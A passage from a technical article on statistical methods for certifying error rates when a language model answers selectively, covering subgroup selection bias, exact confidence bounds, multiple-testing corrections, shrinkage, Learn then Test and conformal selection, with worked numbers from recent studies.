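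An operator can also make a category look reliable by redrawing its boundaries after seeing the results. Suppose a model gets 26 of 30 cardiology questions right, and three of the four errors are among the six questions about children. Redefining the category as adult cardiology raises the score to 23 out of 24, or 96%. Questions about children may be harder, but six are too few to show it, and anyone who looks for a pattern among four errors will probably find one. Ten yes-or-no features of a question produce 20 subgroups defined by one feature and 180 defined by two, and software can now check them all in minutes. Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, argue that when analyses are this abundant, researchers have to account for how they selected the ones they rely on.

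### Error bars for a single category

Correcting for selection requires an error bar that is right for a single category. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) made an early case for reporting the precision of language model tests. The usual error bar is $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the measured accuracy and $n$ is the number of questions. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples approximately follow a normal curve.

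This formula fails in small samples. For 29 right answers out of 30, it gives an interval from 90% to 103%. For 30 out of 30, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the model could never be wrong. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests in which they knew the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. They also warn that a benchmark's overall size doesn't justify using the formula on its sub-tasks, since each sub-task needs its own error bar.

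They recommend two alternatives. One is the Wilson interval, which with z = 1.96 is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The 95% Wilson interval runs from 83% to 99% for a score of 29 out of 30, and from 89% to 100% for a perfect score. An alternative is a Bayesian interval, which starts from the assumption that every accuracy is equally likely. After S right answers to n questions, the accuracy follows a Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 29 out of 30, it also runs from 83% to 99%.

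Neither interval corrects for selecting the category with the best score. In the example, the Wilson interval lies entirely above the true accuracy of 85% only after a perfect score. This happens 0.8% of the time for a category chosen in advance, but 14% of the time for the best of the 20.

Both intervals also assume that the questions are independent. If 30 questions come from six patient histories with five questions each, and results within a history have a correlation of 0.3, they contain about as much information as 14 independent questions. Miller recommends a correction for such clusters, but Bowyer and colleagues found that it also gives unreliable intervals in small samples.

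Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested methods for samples of 15 to 100. The paper also recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong answers and advises against bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the same few answers and are usually too narrow. The accompanying software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 questions.

Arawjo is mainly concerned about tests graded by a language model. If the grader is more lenient in one category than in another, a larger sample will make the false difference look more certain. High agreement between the model and human graders reduces this risk for right-or-wrong answers but does not remove it. Arawjo proposes having people grade a random sample of the answers to estimate the model's bias, then correcting the results for that bias.

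### Confirming on fresh data

The operator can test the chosen category again on questions that weren't used to choose it. In the example, a category that passed by luck has a 4.8% chance of getting at least 29 right again. The chance that any of the 20 categories passes both tests is about 4.5%, compared with 63% for a single test. Only the categories that passed the first test need the second. On average, about one of the 20 passes, so the second test takes about 30 new questions, compared with 600 for the first.

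The second score is an unbiased estimate of accuracy as long as the operator uses it whether it is high or low. Averaging it with the first score brings back some of the first score's upward bias. In the example, the combined score would average 91%, still six points too high. Retesting until the category passes would also bias the estimate upward, because the operator would again be selecting a score for being high.

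If no new questions are available, the operator can use half of the existing data to choose categories and the other half to confirm them. With 15 questions in each half, both scores are much noisier. Müller, Bornkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven controlled subgroup selection in clinical trials*, point out that splitting leaves fewer observations for confirmation and that a failure at the second stage leaves the researcher with nothing.

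### Correcting for the number of categories

The operator can also demand stronger evidence when testing more categories. For each category, the operator calculates a p-value, the probability of a score at least this high if the true accuracy were 85%. The p-value is 4.8% for 29 out of 30 and 0.76% for a perfect score.

The Bonferroni correction limits the familywise error, the probability that at least one accepted claim is false, by dividing the acceptable risk by the number of categories. To keep the chance of accepting any 85% category to at most 5% across 20 categories, the operator accepts only categories with p-values up to 5%/20 = 0.25%. In the example, even a perfect score does not meet this threshold, because a category would need at least 37 questions, all answered correctly.

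The Bonferroni correction is too strict mainly when tests share data. When models are compared on the same questions, Arawjo recommends methods that account for the overlap, such as the Romano-Wolf procedure. Separate categories share no questions, so accounting for overlap would not help here.

An operator with many categories may accept a few mistakes in exchange for automating more of them. The false discovery rate is the expected share of accepted categories that do not deserve it. To keep this rate below 10%, the operator can use a procedure that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995:

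1. Sort the K p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest rank i for which the p-value is at most 10% × i/K.
3. Accept the categories with the i smallest p-values.

With 20 categories, the limit is 0.5% for the first rank, 1% for the second and 5% for the tenth. One perfect score does not pass on its own, because its p-value of 0.76% is above 0.5%. Two perfect scores both pass, because 0.76% is below the second-rank limit of 1%. Categories with 29 out of 30 pass only if at least ten categories score 29 or more. If all 20 categories are 85% accurate, the procedure accepts at least one of them about 1% of the time.

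The 10% limit is an average over all the accepted categories and does not apply to each one individually. That may suit a company sorting routine enquiries, but it is a poor basis for automating answers about drug doses, where the category accepted by mistake could be one where wrong answers are dangerous.

### Shrinking estimates towards the average

Shrinkage changes the estimates instead of the standard for accepting them. It pulls each category's score towards the overall average, and pulls harder when the sample is small. If $\bar y_c$ is the measured accuracy in category c, $n_c$ is the number of questions and μ is the average accuracy across categories, the estimate is

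$$\hat p_c = \frac{n_c\,\bar y_c + m\,\mu}{n_c+m}.$$

Adding the constant $m$ works like adding $m$ imaginary questions answered at the average accuracy, so the average has a weight of $m/(n_c+m)$. *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Naive Bayes* (2026) uses the same form of weight for a different prediction problem.

Empirical Bayes methods estimate m from the categories themselves. Suppose the 20 measured scores average 85% and have a standard deviation of 8.2 points. Chance alone accounts for 6.5 points, so the standard deviation τ of the true accuracies is about $\sqrt{8.2^2-6.5^2}=5$ points. Then

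$$m=\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\tau^2}-1=\frac{0.85\times0.15}{0.05^2}-1=50,$$

and the estimate for a category with 29 right answers out of 30 is

$$\frac{29+50\times0.85}{30+50}\approx 89.4\%.$$

The operator would now expect an error rate of about 11% instead of 3%. A category with 290 right answers out of 300 has the same raw score, but its estimate would fall only to 95%. If the measured scores varied no more than expected by chance, τ would be zero and every estimate would be 85%, which is the correct value in the original example.

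If the true accuracies follow the assumed distribution, a shrunken estimate is right on average, even for the category that scored highest. But estimating that distribution from only 20 scores is unreliable. Twenty equally accurate categories would show a spread of 8.2 points or more about 5% of the time, so the estimated 5-point difference in true accuracy could be due to chance.

A multilevel, or hierarchical, model accounts for this uncertainty by using a range of values for μ and τ. It can also separate several sources of variation. *DEPART* (2026) uses one to study results by model, benchmark and language, where many combinations of language and benchmark have only a single trial. The multilevel model estimates how much of the difference between languages comes from the language itself and how much from its combination with a particular model or benchmark. An operator could use the same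 approach to find out whether a low score in paediatrics is common to all models or specific to one.

### When a small category really is different

Shrinkage assumes that the categories resemble one another. Suppose the model's true accuracy on questions about a rare disease is 60%, and it gets 6 of 10 test questions right. With the same μ and m, the shrunken estimate is 81%, so the operator would expect about half as many errors as the model actually makes. The operator could not detect the problem from these ten answers, because the Wilson interval for 6 out of 10 runs from 31% to 83%, which includes 81%. An expert who knows that the disease is unusual could leave the category out of the pool or shrink its estimate towards those for other rare diseases instead.

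Shrinkage can also produce error bars that are too narrow. *Priors and parameterizations for Bayesian regression with categorical variables and interactions* (2026) compares weak and strong forms of shrinkage in models where the effect of one variable may depend on the category. Strong shrinkage gave the most precise results when the effects were the same in every category. When the effects differed, its error bars missed the true values too often, and a milder form worked best.

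*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that smoothing across subdomains can add bias when data are scarce, but its evidence is weak. In one comparison on its smaller dataset, the hierarchical method's estimate of overall reliability was off by 0.0128, compared with 0.0127 for a method without pooling. Overall reliability is also a poor test of this risk, because estimates that are too high in one subdomain and too low in another can cancel out.

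### Searching for a reliable subgroup

Medical statisticians have faced the same problem for decades, because a drug that fails on average may still seem to help some group of patients. Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell, whom Müller and colleagues quote, compared choosing the subgroup after the trial to writing "first past the post" on a betting slip instead of a horse's name. Statisticians traditionally advise naming a few plausible subgroups beforehand. Newer methods let researchers search for a subgroup and still limit the chance of a false claim.

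Cheng, Spector and Janson (2025), in *Chiseling*, start with the whole population and cut it down step by step. For a selective answering system, the procedure would work as follows:

1. The operator sets a minimum accuracy, such as 90%, and begins with all test questions in the group and their results hidden.
2. Using earlier knowledge or a small opening sample, the operator removes the kind of question that seems least reliable and looks at the results for the removed questions only.
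3. The operator uses everything revealed so far to decide what to remove next. Any method of prediction is allowed.
4. At chosen points, the operator tests whether average accuracy in the remaining group exceeds the minimum. The search ends when a test succeeds or the allowance for error runs out.

The results inside the group have not influenced its boundaries, so they still behave like a fresh random sample. Removed questions can never return. The tests share a total error allowance α, such as 5%. If the tests use $\alpha_0, \alpha_1, \ldots$, the operator must keep

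$$1-\prod_t(1-\alpha_t)\le\alpha.$$

Two tests, each with a 2.5% chance of error, would bring the total chance of error to 4.9%. Each test also has to allow for the failure of the earlier ones, because the groups overlap. For right-or-wrong results, Cheng and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds at any sample size if the cases are independent and come from the same distribution. Applied to the 20 categories with a minimum of 85%, the procedure would wrongly report a group as reliable at most 5% of the time.

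Ordinary data splitting uses only one part of the data to choose the group, while chiseling keeps learning from each case it removes. In one simulation with 1,500 cases, chiseling's best result was 38% better than data splitting's best, on a measure that combines the size of the group with how far its average exceeds the minimum.

The guarantee covers only the group's average. A group could pass at 92% accuracy even if it contained a small set of questions that the model nearly always got wrong. Müller and colleagues aim for a stricter result, in which the expected outcome meets the target for every kind of patient in the group. In one of their examples, the task is to identify trial participants who are safe enough to go without monitoring after a dose, much as an operator decides which answers can go out without review.

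This stricter aim requires stronger assumptions. When patients differ on continuous measurements such as blood pressure, no method can control the error rate under all possible conditions and still reliably find useful groups. Müller and colleagues offer two methods. One assumes a standard regression formula, and the other assumes only that the expected outcome never falls as certain measurements rise. For a selective answering system, the second would assume that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. That assumption fails for groups like the worst one in the celebrity photographs, where more confident answers were less accurate.

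### Rejecting sound categories

Strict rules protect against categories that scored well by luck, but they also reject good ones. Suppose 15 of the 20 categories are 85% accurate and the other five are 97%. The last column of the table shows how likely each rule is to accept a given 97% category.

| Rule | Chance of accepting any category if all 20 are 85% accurate | Chance of accepting a given 97% category |
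|---|---|---|
| At least 29 of 30 | 63% | 77% |
| At least 29 of 30, then again on 30 new questions | 4.5% | 60% |
| Bonferroni, 5% familywise error | 0% | 0% |
| 10% false discovery rate | 1% | 35% |

In this mixture, about one in six of the categories that pass a single test are only 85% accurate. A second test reduces that share to about 1% and still accepts most of the good categories. At this sample size, the Bonferroni correction accepts no categories at all, good or bad. Shrinkage can be just as strict. With m = 50 and a requirement of 95%, the estimate for a category that is truly 97% accurate will usually fall below the requirement until the category has about 250 test questions.

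A category that fails to pass is therefore not necessarily unreliable. If the operator requires 95% accuracy, the Wilson interval for a score of 26 or less out of 30 lies wholly below the requirement, which is good evidence that the category falls short. For scores from 27 to 30, the interval includes 95%, and the operator needs more questions to decide. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes sampling until the interval reaches a width set in advance. This is safer than stopping when the score looks good, though not completely neutral, because intervals are narrower for scores near 100%. The added samples have to be new questions from the category, since repeated attempts at old ones reveal little about the rest of it.

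When there is too little data to show that a model serves a group badly, people in that group may go unprotected. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, Adu Bonsu (2026) looked for groups of intensive-care patients in which two models differed in how well they predicted deaths. Of the 156 subgroups with a calculable minimum sample size, only 57 met it, and none of those combined three characteristics. No subgroup met the full definition of high priority, but Adu Bonsu warns that this does not prove there is no important disagreement.

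The same study also shows that small subgroups can produce false differences. In simulations where the models did not truly differ, the method detected a difference in 61% of subgroups with 25 patients, about twice as often as its formula predicted. The rankings of real subgroups in two sets of patients were also almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03. Part of that mismatch may come from comparing two different measures, but rankings of small groups often fail to repeat, as happened with the single-model profiles in Cacioli's atlas.

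A fixed minimum sample size withholds answers only from people with unusual questions. Test sets contain few questions about rare diseases or in less common languages, so a system may leave such questions unanswered indefinitely even if the model handles them well. Together, these small categories can make up a large part of the demand. The operator can write or commission new test questions for them, starting with the categories that came closest to passing. Until then, the operator can merge similar categories and test them as one, although the combined score could hide poor performance in one of them.

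## Setting a threshold with a stated error guarantee

An operator who chose a category before testing it still has to show that the answers the system releases in that category are accurate enough. The Wilson interval is an approximation whose true confidence can fall slightly below the stated level. Methods that certify a threshold therefore tend to use an exact bound, which C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. Its confidence is never lower than stated, as long as the calibration questions are drawn independently from the questions the system will face.

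### The exact bound

Suppose the operator fixes a threshold and runs the system on the calibration set. The system releases n answers, and k of them are wrong. The upper bound U is the error rate at which a result this good, or better, would happen with probability δ:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,U^{i}(1-U)^{n-i}=\delta.$$

With δ = 5%, the operator can state with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most U. The 95% describes the method in this sense, that if the true error rate were above the limit, the test would pass at most 5% of the time. The formula in *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) sets U to the 95th percentile of a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution, which a spreadsheet can compute.

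If none of the answers is wrong, the equation reduces to $(1-U)^n=\delta$. To show an error rate of at most 5%, the operator needs

$$0.95^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{that is,}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4,$$

or 59 answers without a mistake. Each mistake raises the number required.

| Mistakes allowed | Answers needed | Chance of passing if the true error rate is 2% | Chance of passing if it is 1% |
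|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% | 87% |

The smallest test needs few labelled answers, but a category with a 2% error rate fails it 70% of the time. Larger tests fail good categories less often. Only released answers count, so if the threshold releases 60% of the questions, collecting 59 answers takes about 98 labelled questions. Meeting a 1% error limit takes 299 released answers without a mistake. By the same calculation, the category with 29 right answers out of 30 in the previous section has an upper bound of 14.9% on its error rate, and even 30 right answers out of 30 would give a bound of 9.5%.

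### Why trying several thresholds weakens the guarantee

The bound holds for one threshold fixed in advance. Suppose the true error rate is just above 5% at every level of confidence, and the operator tries three thresholds, which release 59, 93 and 124 calibration answers. Each threshold has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is about 9%, rather than 15%, because the thresholds share most of their answers. Extending a failed test from 59 answers to 93 and then 124 carries the same 9% risk.

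The example below uses an invented calibration set, five thresholds and an error limit of 5%. The p-value is the probability of seeing no more mistakes than were observed if the true error rate were 5%. It is at most 0.05 exactly when the 95% upper bound on the error rate is at or below the limit.

| Threshold | Answers released | Wrong | Observed error rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 70 | 0 | 0.0% | 2.8% |
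| 0.90 | 140 | 1 | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 0.85 | 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| 0.80 | 260 | 8 | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| 0.75 | 340 | 10 | 2.9% | 4.5% |

An operator who tests each of the five thresholds at the 5% level and keeps the passing one that answers the most questions will choose 0.75. The stated 95% confidence no longer applies to that choice, because running five tests gives five chances for a threshold to pass by luck.

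### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each threshold as a separate hypothesis and limit the familywise error, the probability of certifying even one threshold that breaks the limit. For selective answering, the procedure is:

1. Before looking at the calibration results, fix the error limit α, the failure probability δ and a list of K thresholds.
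2. For each threshold, count the released answers n and the mistakes k, and calculate the p-value as in the table, with α in place of 5%.
3. Certify thresholds by one of two rules, also chosen in advance. The Bonferroni rule certifies every threshold with a p-value of at most δ/K. The fixed-order rule tests the thresholds in a set order, usually from strictest to most generous, certifies each one with a p-value of at most δ, and stops at the first failure.
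4. Use the most generous certified threshold. If there is none, abstain on every question in the category.

The fixed-order rule needs no correction for testing multiple thresholds. It stops at the first threshold that fails, so it can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

In the table, the Bonferroni rule requires a p-value of at most 5%/5 = 1%, so it certifies only the threshold of 0.90 and releases 140 answers. The fixed-order rule certifies 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, then stops at 0.80 and does not test 0.75. It releases 200 answers.

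The number of answers the Bonferroni correction requires grows slowly with the number of thresholds tested. If there are no mistakes, certifying a 5% limit takes 59 answers for one threshold, 90 for five and 194 for a thousand. The fixed-order rule doesn't require these extra answers, but its result depends on where it starts. A threshold that releases fewer than 59 answers can't pass at a 5% limit, so a sequence that begins there certifies no thresholds. Even a sequence that begins at a threshold releasing more answers can fail because of one confident mistake. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a compromise that divides δ among several starting points.

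Operators with plenty of data can instead split it in half, as they can when choosing categories. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes this approach for thresholds. Operators choose a threshold on the first half and test only that threshold on the second, so the plain Clopper-Pearson bound applies.

### Calibrating language models with confidence intervals

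*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) applies these ideas to language models with a method called CIC (confidence-interval-based calibration). CIC works with any confidence score because it uses the score only to rank answers. It computes an upper bound on the error rate at each threshold, then picks the threshold that lets the model answer the most questions while keeping the bound within the limit.

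Dong and Shinnou's proof covers a list of thresholds fixed in advance, with δ divided among them. The printed algorithm instead tests every score in the calibration set at the full δ and keeps the passing threshold that lets the system answer the most questions. They describe this as fixed-order testing, but the algorithm does not stop at the first failure. On the table above, it would choose 0.75. An operator who wants the guarantee should add the stopping step or divide δ among the thresholds.

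COIN, an earlier method of the same design, requires every stricter threshold to pass as well. Taken literally, that rule would certify no threshold, because the strictest ones release too few answers to pass, so the sequence has to begin at a threshold that releases enough answers.

Dong and Shinnou tested seven older open models on commonsense and trivia questions. They measured confidence by the agreement among ten sampled answers and repeated the calibration on 100 random splits of the data. With an error limit of 10% and the Clopper-Pearson bound, the models' average error rates on the test halves ranged from 7.1% to 9.2%. These averages are encouraging, but the guarantee applies to individual thresholds, and the paper does not report how many had error rates above the limit. Several models averaged 9.2% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If their error rates were normally distributed,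 about one split in eight would have exceeded 10%, though chance variation in the test questions would account for some of those.

CIC can use Hoeffding's inequality instead of the Clopper-Pearson bound, which adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the observed error rate. Hoeffding is simpler to calculate, but it takes 600 answers without a mistake to show that the error rate is at most 5%, compared with 59 for Clopper-Pearson. On the trivia questions, with a 5% limit, the Hoeffding version found no threshold in any of the 100 splits for six of the seven models, while the Clopper-Pearson version found one in every split for four of the seven.

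Certificates deserve more suspicion when they are rare. On the commonsense questions, the Clopper-Pearson version found a threshold for Vicuna-13B at the 5% limit in only 14 of 100 splits, and the average error rate in those 14 was 5.5%. The guarantee limits how often the procedure produces a bad threshold, not what share of the thresholds it produces are bad. If an operator tested 100 categories that all broke the limit, about five could still receive certificates, all of them false.

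### Controlling the average share of wrong answers

Conformal selection controls a different quantity. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, start with a batch of new cases and select those likely to have a wanted outcome, while limiting the expected share of wrong selections. For selective answering, the wanted outcome is a right answer. With n calibration answers, one version of the method gives new answer j the p-value

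$$p_j=\frac{1+\text{wrong calibration answers with higher confidence than } j}{n+1}.$$

The system then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure from the previous section to select which new answers to release, replacing the 10% used there with the target share of wrong answers.

Suppose there are 999 calibration answers, 200 new answers and a target error rate of 5% among released answers. Suppose also that 24 wrong calibration answers have higher confidence than the 100th most confident new answer. That new answer's p-value is (24 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 2.5%, which equals the limit for rank 100, 5% × 100/200, so the system can release the 100 most confident new answers. About 2.5% of all questions get a wrong answer with confidence this high, and the system releases answers to half of the questions, so about 5% of the released answers should be wrong.

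Ordinary conformal prediction does not give this control. Jin and Candès searched for molecules active against HIV in a dataset where only 3% were active. They built prediction sets with 90% coverage and selected the molecules whose set contained only "active". About 90% of all the sets contained the true outcome, but about 80% of the selected molecules were inactive. Most of the other sets contained both outcomes, which made them correct but uninformative, so the errors were concentrated among the selected molecules.

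Conformal selection guarantees that the error rate stays within the target on average over many calibration sets and batches. A particular batch can exceed the target, and at a 5% target many will. Learn then Test instead gives one fixed threshold that meets the limit with a stated probability. Conformal selection's guarantee is weaker, but it usually allows more answers. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) reports that on HumanEval+, a small set of programming problems, conformal selection accepted all of one accurate model's answers, while an older method that limits risk with high probability accepted 1%.

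The COIN experiments seem to show the opposite. With the error rate limited to 15% on commonsense questions, COIN kept 85% of one model's right answers, 36 percentage points more than a method based on conformal selection. But the researchers scored a method as keeping no right answers in any trial where its test error rate exceeded the limit. This scoring penalises a method that aims to meet the limit only on average.

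An average guarantee can also fail if the operator scans all thresholds and keeps the largest one that looks acceptable. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample to an earlier method that does this. Its replacement method starts from a threshold already known to be safe and searches only a short distance beyond it. Suppose the system answers half of the questions at that safe threshold, with a 3% error rate, and the limit is 5%. With 999 calibration questions, the paper's simpler certificate allows the search to add at most seven calibration answers.

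### ProbeGuard: unanimous and wrong

Every method so far depends on a confidence score that varies between answers. Agreement among repeated samples doesn't provide one when the samples all match, because every unanimous answer gets the same score. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, studied this problem in a medical question-answering system built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The system answers each multiple-choice question eight times. If the answers differ, it searches medical texts for evidence on the disputed points and tries again, until all eight answers agree or it reaches the limit of eight rounds.

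On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers matched in the first round for 746 questions (59%), and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a much harder set, 79.0% of unanimous answers were wrong. In one example, a patient developed pneumonia after a week in hospital with a stroke. All eight answers named a bacterium typical of infections caught outside hospital, and none accounted for the hospital stay.

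ProbeGuard, a method for deciding when to abstain, uses the record of how agreement formed. For contested questions, it uses signals such as how quickly the votes converged and how long a minority answer survived. For unanimous votes, it adds two checks. A language program compares the conclusions of the eight explanations and measures how far they support one another. The system also searches for evidence against the answer, shows that evidence to the model and has the model answer eight more times. The share of answers that stay the same is the "keep rate".

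On MedQA, the counter-evidence overturned 14.0% of the wrong unanimous votes and 4.2% of the right ones. Asking the model to reconsider without new documents overturned none, so the evidence caused the changes. Because far more votes were right than wrong, these rates imply that about 27 right votes changed and only 14 wrong ones. A changed vote is therefore a reason to abstain rather than to adopt the new answer. The check takes a median of 114 seconds per question, compared with 72 for the original answer.

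Across all MedQA questions, the combined signals had an AUROC of 0.696. Agreement in the final round scored 0.512, close to chance, because the system usually continues until everyone agrees. The spread of answers in the first round is a fairer comparison, and it scored 0.681 with no extra computation. Among unanimous votes, where that spread is always zero, the two added checks together scored 0.685. Average token probability, which takes almost no extra computation, scored 0.680 on the same votes, and combining it with the checks gave 0.730. Much of the benefit may therefore be possible without the slow search for counter-evidence.

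### Separate calibration for unanimous and contested questions

Wang, Wang and Yang calibrated unanimous questions separately from those on which the system reached agreement later. The system did not answer questions on which it never reached agreement. They tested 20 levels of coverage in each calibrated group and used the Bonferroni rule to divide a 5% failure probability equally among the 40 tests, which allowed 0.125% for each. They preferred the Bonferroni rule to the fixed-order rule because, under the latter, one wrong answer among the few highest-scoring questions could end the sequence of tests at once.

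With a 15% error limit, the system answered 55.3% of the unanimous MedQA questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. These are averages over 50 random splits into calibration and test halves, and no split exceeded the limit. The answered questions make up about 32% of the whole set. With all the questions calibrated together, Learn then Test found no threshold at any limit tried. Calibrating each group separately helped, but it certified a threshold mainly for the easier group. A group whose ordinary error rate is above the limit received no threshold.

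The 15% limit is also less demanding than it looks, because unanimous answers were wrong 13.4% of the time before any abstention. The system could have answered all of them and stayed within the limit, but it withheld nearly half because the calibration set was too small to prove this. At that error rate, the system would need roughly 4,500 calibration questions for an even chance of certifying all the answers under these corrections. When the researchers enlarged the calibration set to 875 unanimous questions, coverage rose to 89.2%. The larger set also produced the first certificate at a 10% limit, which covered 21.9% of unanimous questions with an observed error rate of 6.5%.

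The certificate covers unanimous questions as a whole. Wang, Wang and Yang also measured how well the shared threshold worked in each specialty with at least 25 unanimous questions.

| Specialty | Unanimous questions | Error rate before abstention | Share answered | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 42 | 14.3% | 70% | 9.0% |
| Haematology | 29 | 17.2% | 69% | 13.3% |
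| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 51 | 11.8% | 66% | 14.5% |
| Gastroenterology | 57 | 15.8% | 60% | 11.1% |
| Paediatrics | 35 | 11.4% | 60% | 8.9% |
| Psychiatry | 33 | 12.1% | 59% | 7.3% |
| Nephrology | 30 | 13.3% | 59% | 8.4% |
| Emergency medicine | 42 | 26.2% | 57% | 19.1% |
| Infectious diseases | 36 | 13.9% | 57% | 10.0% |
| Endocrinology | 51 | 11.8% | 52% | 4.0% |
| Neurology | 37 | 10.8% | 49% | 7.7% |

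Emergency medicine exceeded the 15% limit even though the group as a whole was well below it. The researchers suggest that acute cases affecting several organs lead the system to make the same hasty assumption in all eight answers. However, the numbers are small. The system answered about 24 of the 42 emergency questions and got about five wrong. With a true error rate of 15%, it would get at least that many wrong 29% of the time. The specialty's 11 errors before abstention are more unusual, but if every specialty had the same 13.4% error rate, there would still be a roughly one in five chance that at least one of them looked this bad.

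In obstetrics and gynaecology, abstention raised the error rate from 11.8% to 14.5%, because most of the answers the system withheld were correct. That result is based on only six errors. An operator who needs the limit to hold in each specialty has to calibrate each specialty separately, which takes more data and a correction for the number of specialties.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A certified threshold limits the average error rate, so the risk for a single answer can be much higher than the limit. Suppose a system releases 1,000 answers in a category, of which 900 have a 2% chance of being wrong and 100 have a 32% chance. The system makes 50 mistakes on average, which exactly meets a 5% limit, but someone who asks one of the 100 harder questions faces more than six times that risk.

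The certificate applies only while new questions resemble the calibration set, because the error rate would rise to 17% if half of the released answers were to the harder kind of question. A new model, prompt or document collection also requires a new calibration. Errors in grading the calibration answers can also invalidate the certificate, since the bound is calculated as if every label were correct.

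A threshold can still work reasonably well when its guarantee no longer applies. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) chose thresholds on one set of long factual answers and applied them to another. Error rates were worse but stayed broadly close to the targets. Terven and colleagues found a much larger failure when they moved from trivia to search questions, so an operator cannot assume that a threshold will transfer.

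Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested for this problem using small models that choose from a list of options. They certified thresholds with the fixed-order rule at a 10% limit, then changed the subject matter, the wording of the options or how often each option was right. The error rate exceeded the limit in three to five of 27 tests with their best confidence score, and in five to 15 with the model's highest option probability as the score. The calibration allowed a 10% chance of failure even without any change, so the increase in failures with the better score was modest. Saeed and colleagues state that no method can guarantee the limit for changes nobody has seen.

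Operators can watch for some of these changes without labelling new answers. Saeed and colleagues compared how often the model chose each option in its latest 50 decisions with the usual frequencies. This detected 95% to 99% of the changes in how often each option was right. Monitors based on confidence or on the text of the questions had missed these changes. After an alarm, their system switches to a stricter threshold. The stricter threshold has no error guarantee for the new questions either, so the operator has to label a sample of them and calibrate again.

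## Guaranteeing the error rate in many categories at once

An operator who certifies 20 categories separately takes up to a 5% risk of a false certificate in each one. If all 20 had error rates just above the limit, the chance of at least one false certificate would be as high as 64%. To promise that every certified category meets the limit, the operator has to control this overall chance, called the familywise error rate.

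With the Bonferroni correction, each of the 20 categories gets 0.25% of a 5% failure probability. To show that a category's error rate is at most 5%, the operator then needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05/20)}{\ln 0.95} \approx 116.8,$$

or 117 released answers without a mistake, compared with 59 for a single category. Twenty categories need 2,340 such answers instead of 1,180. With the fixed-order rule, trying many thresholds within a category does not raise the number further, as *CascadeFilter* (2026) notes for a similar search.

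Separate guarantees may be enough if each hospital department relies only on its own certificate. A board that relies on all 20 certificates to approve the whole system needs the joint guarantee. With few categories, a joint guarantee only slightly reduces the share of items the system can accept. In Gurram's receipt data, that share was 17.1% with separate guarantees for three groups, 16.0% with a joint guarantee, and 9.1% with a single threshold.

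Rare categories are the hardest to certify. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, tested rules that turn a classifier's output for a skin image into an action, such as urgent referral or routine follow-up. The chosen rule sent none of the 42 calibration cases of squamous-cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, to routine follow-up. But the study ran about 1,350 tests, several for each of many candidate rules, and after correcting for them the upper bound on the error rate was 21.6%. Without the correction it would have been 6.9%, still above the 5% limit. With the correction, certifying the rule for this cancer would require 199 cases without an error. Li and Yu certify the rule for severe cases as a whole but refuse to certify it for this cancer separately.

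Refusing to certify a category doesn't show that its error rate is too high. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) shows the same problem in audits for unfair treatment. An audit certified the same artificial gap of 0.15 in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120. For groups too small to test, the paper recommends looking at other evidence, such as which features the system uses.

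### Predicting whether a category can pass

An operator can estimate the chance of a certificate before paying for labels. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, call this chance "availability". Suppose J categories share a failure probability δ, and a category will have n released calibration answers. The operator first finds e, the largest number of mistakes that would still pass the exact test at level δ/J. If the true error rate is r, the availability is the probability of making no more than e mistakes:

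$$\sum_{i=0}^{e}\binom{n}{i}r^i(1-r)^{n-i}.$$

With an error limit of 10%, a true error rate of 5% and a failure probability of 5%, these are the numbers of released answers that give each category an 80% chance of passing:

| Categories | Released answers needed in each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 179 |
| 5 | 287 |
| 50 | 450 |
| 500 | 600 |

If the true error rate is 9% instead of 5%, each of the fifty categories needs 13,407 answers. A normal approximation shows why the margin between the true error rate and the limit α matters so much more than the number of categories:

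$$n \approx \left(\frac{z\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}+0.84\sqrt{r(1-r)}}{\alpha-r}\right)^2.$$

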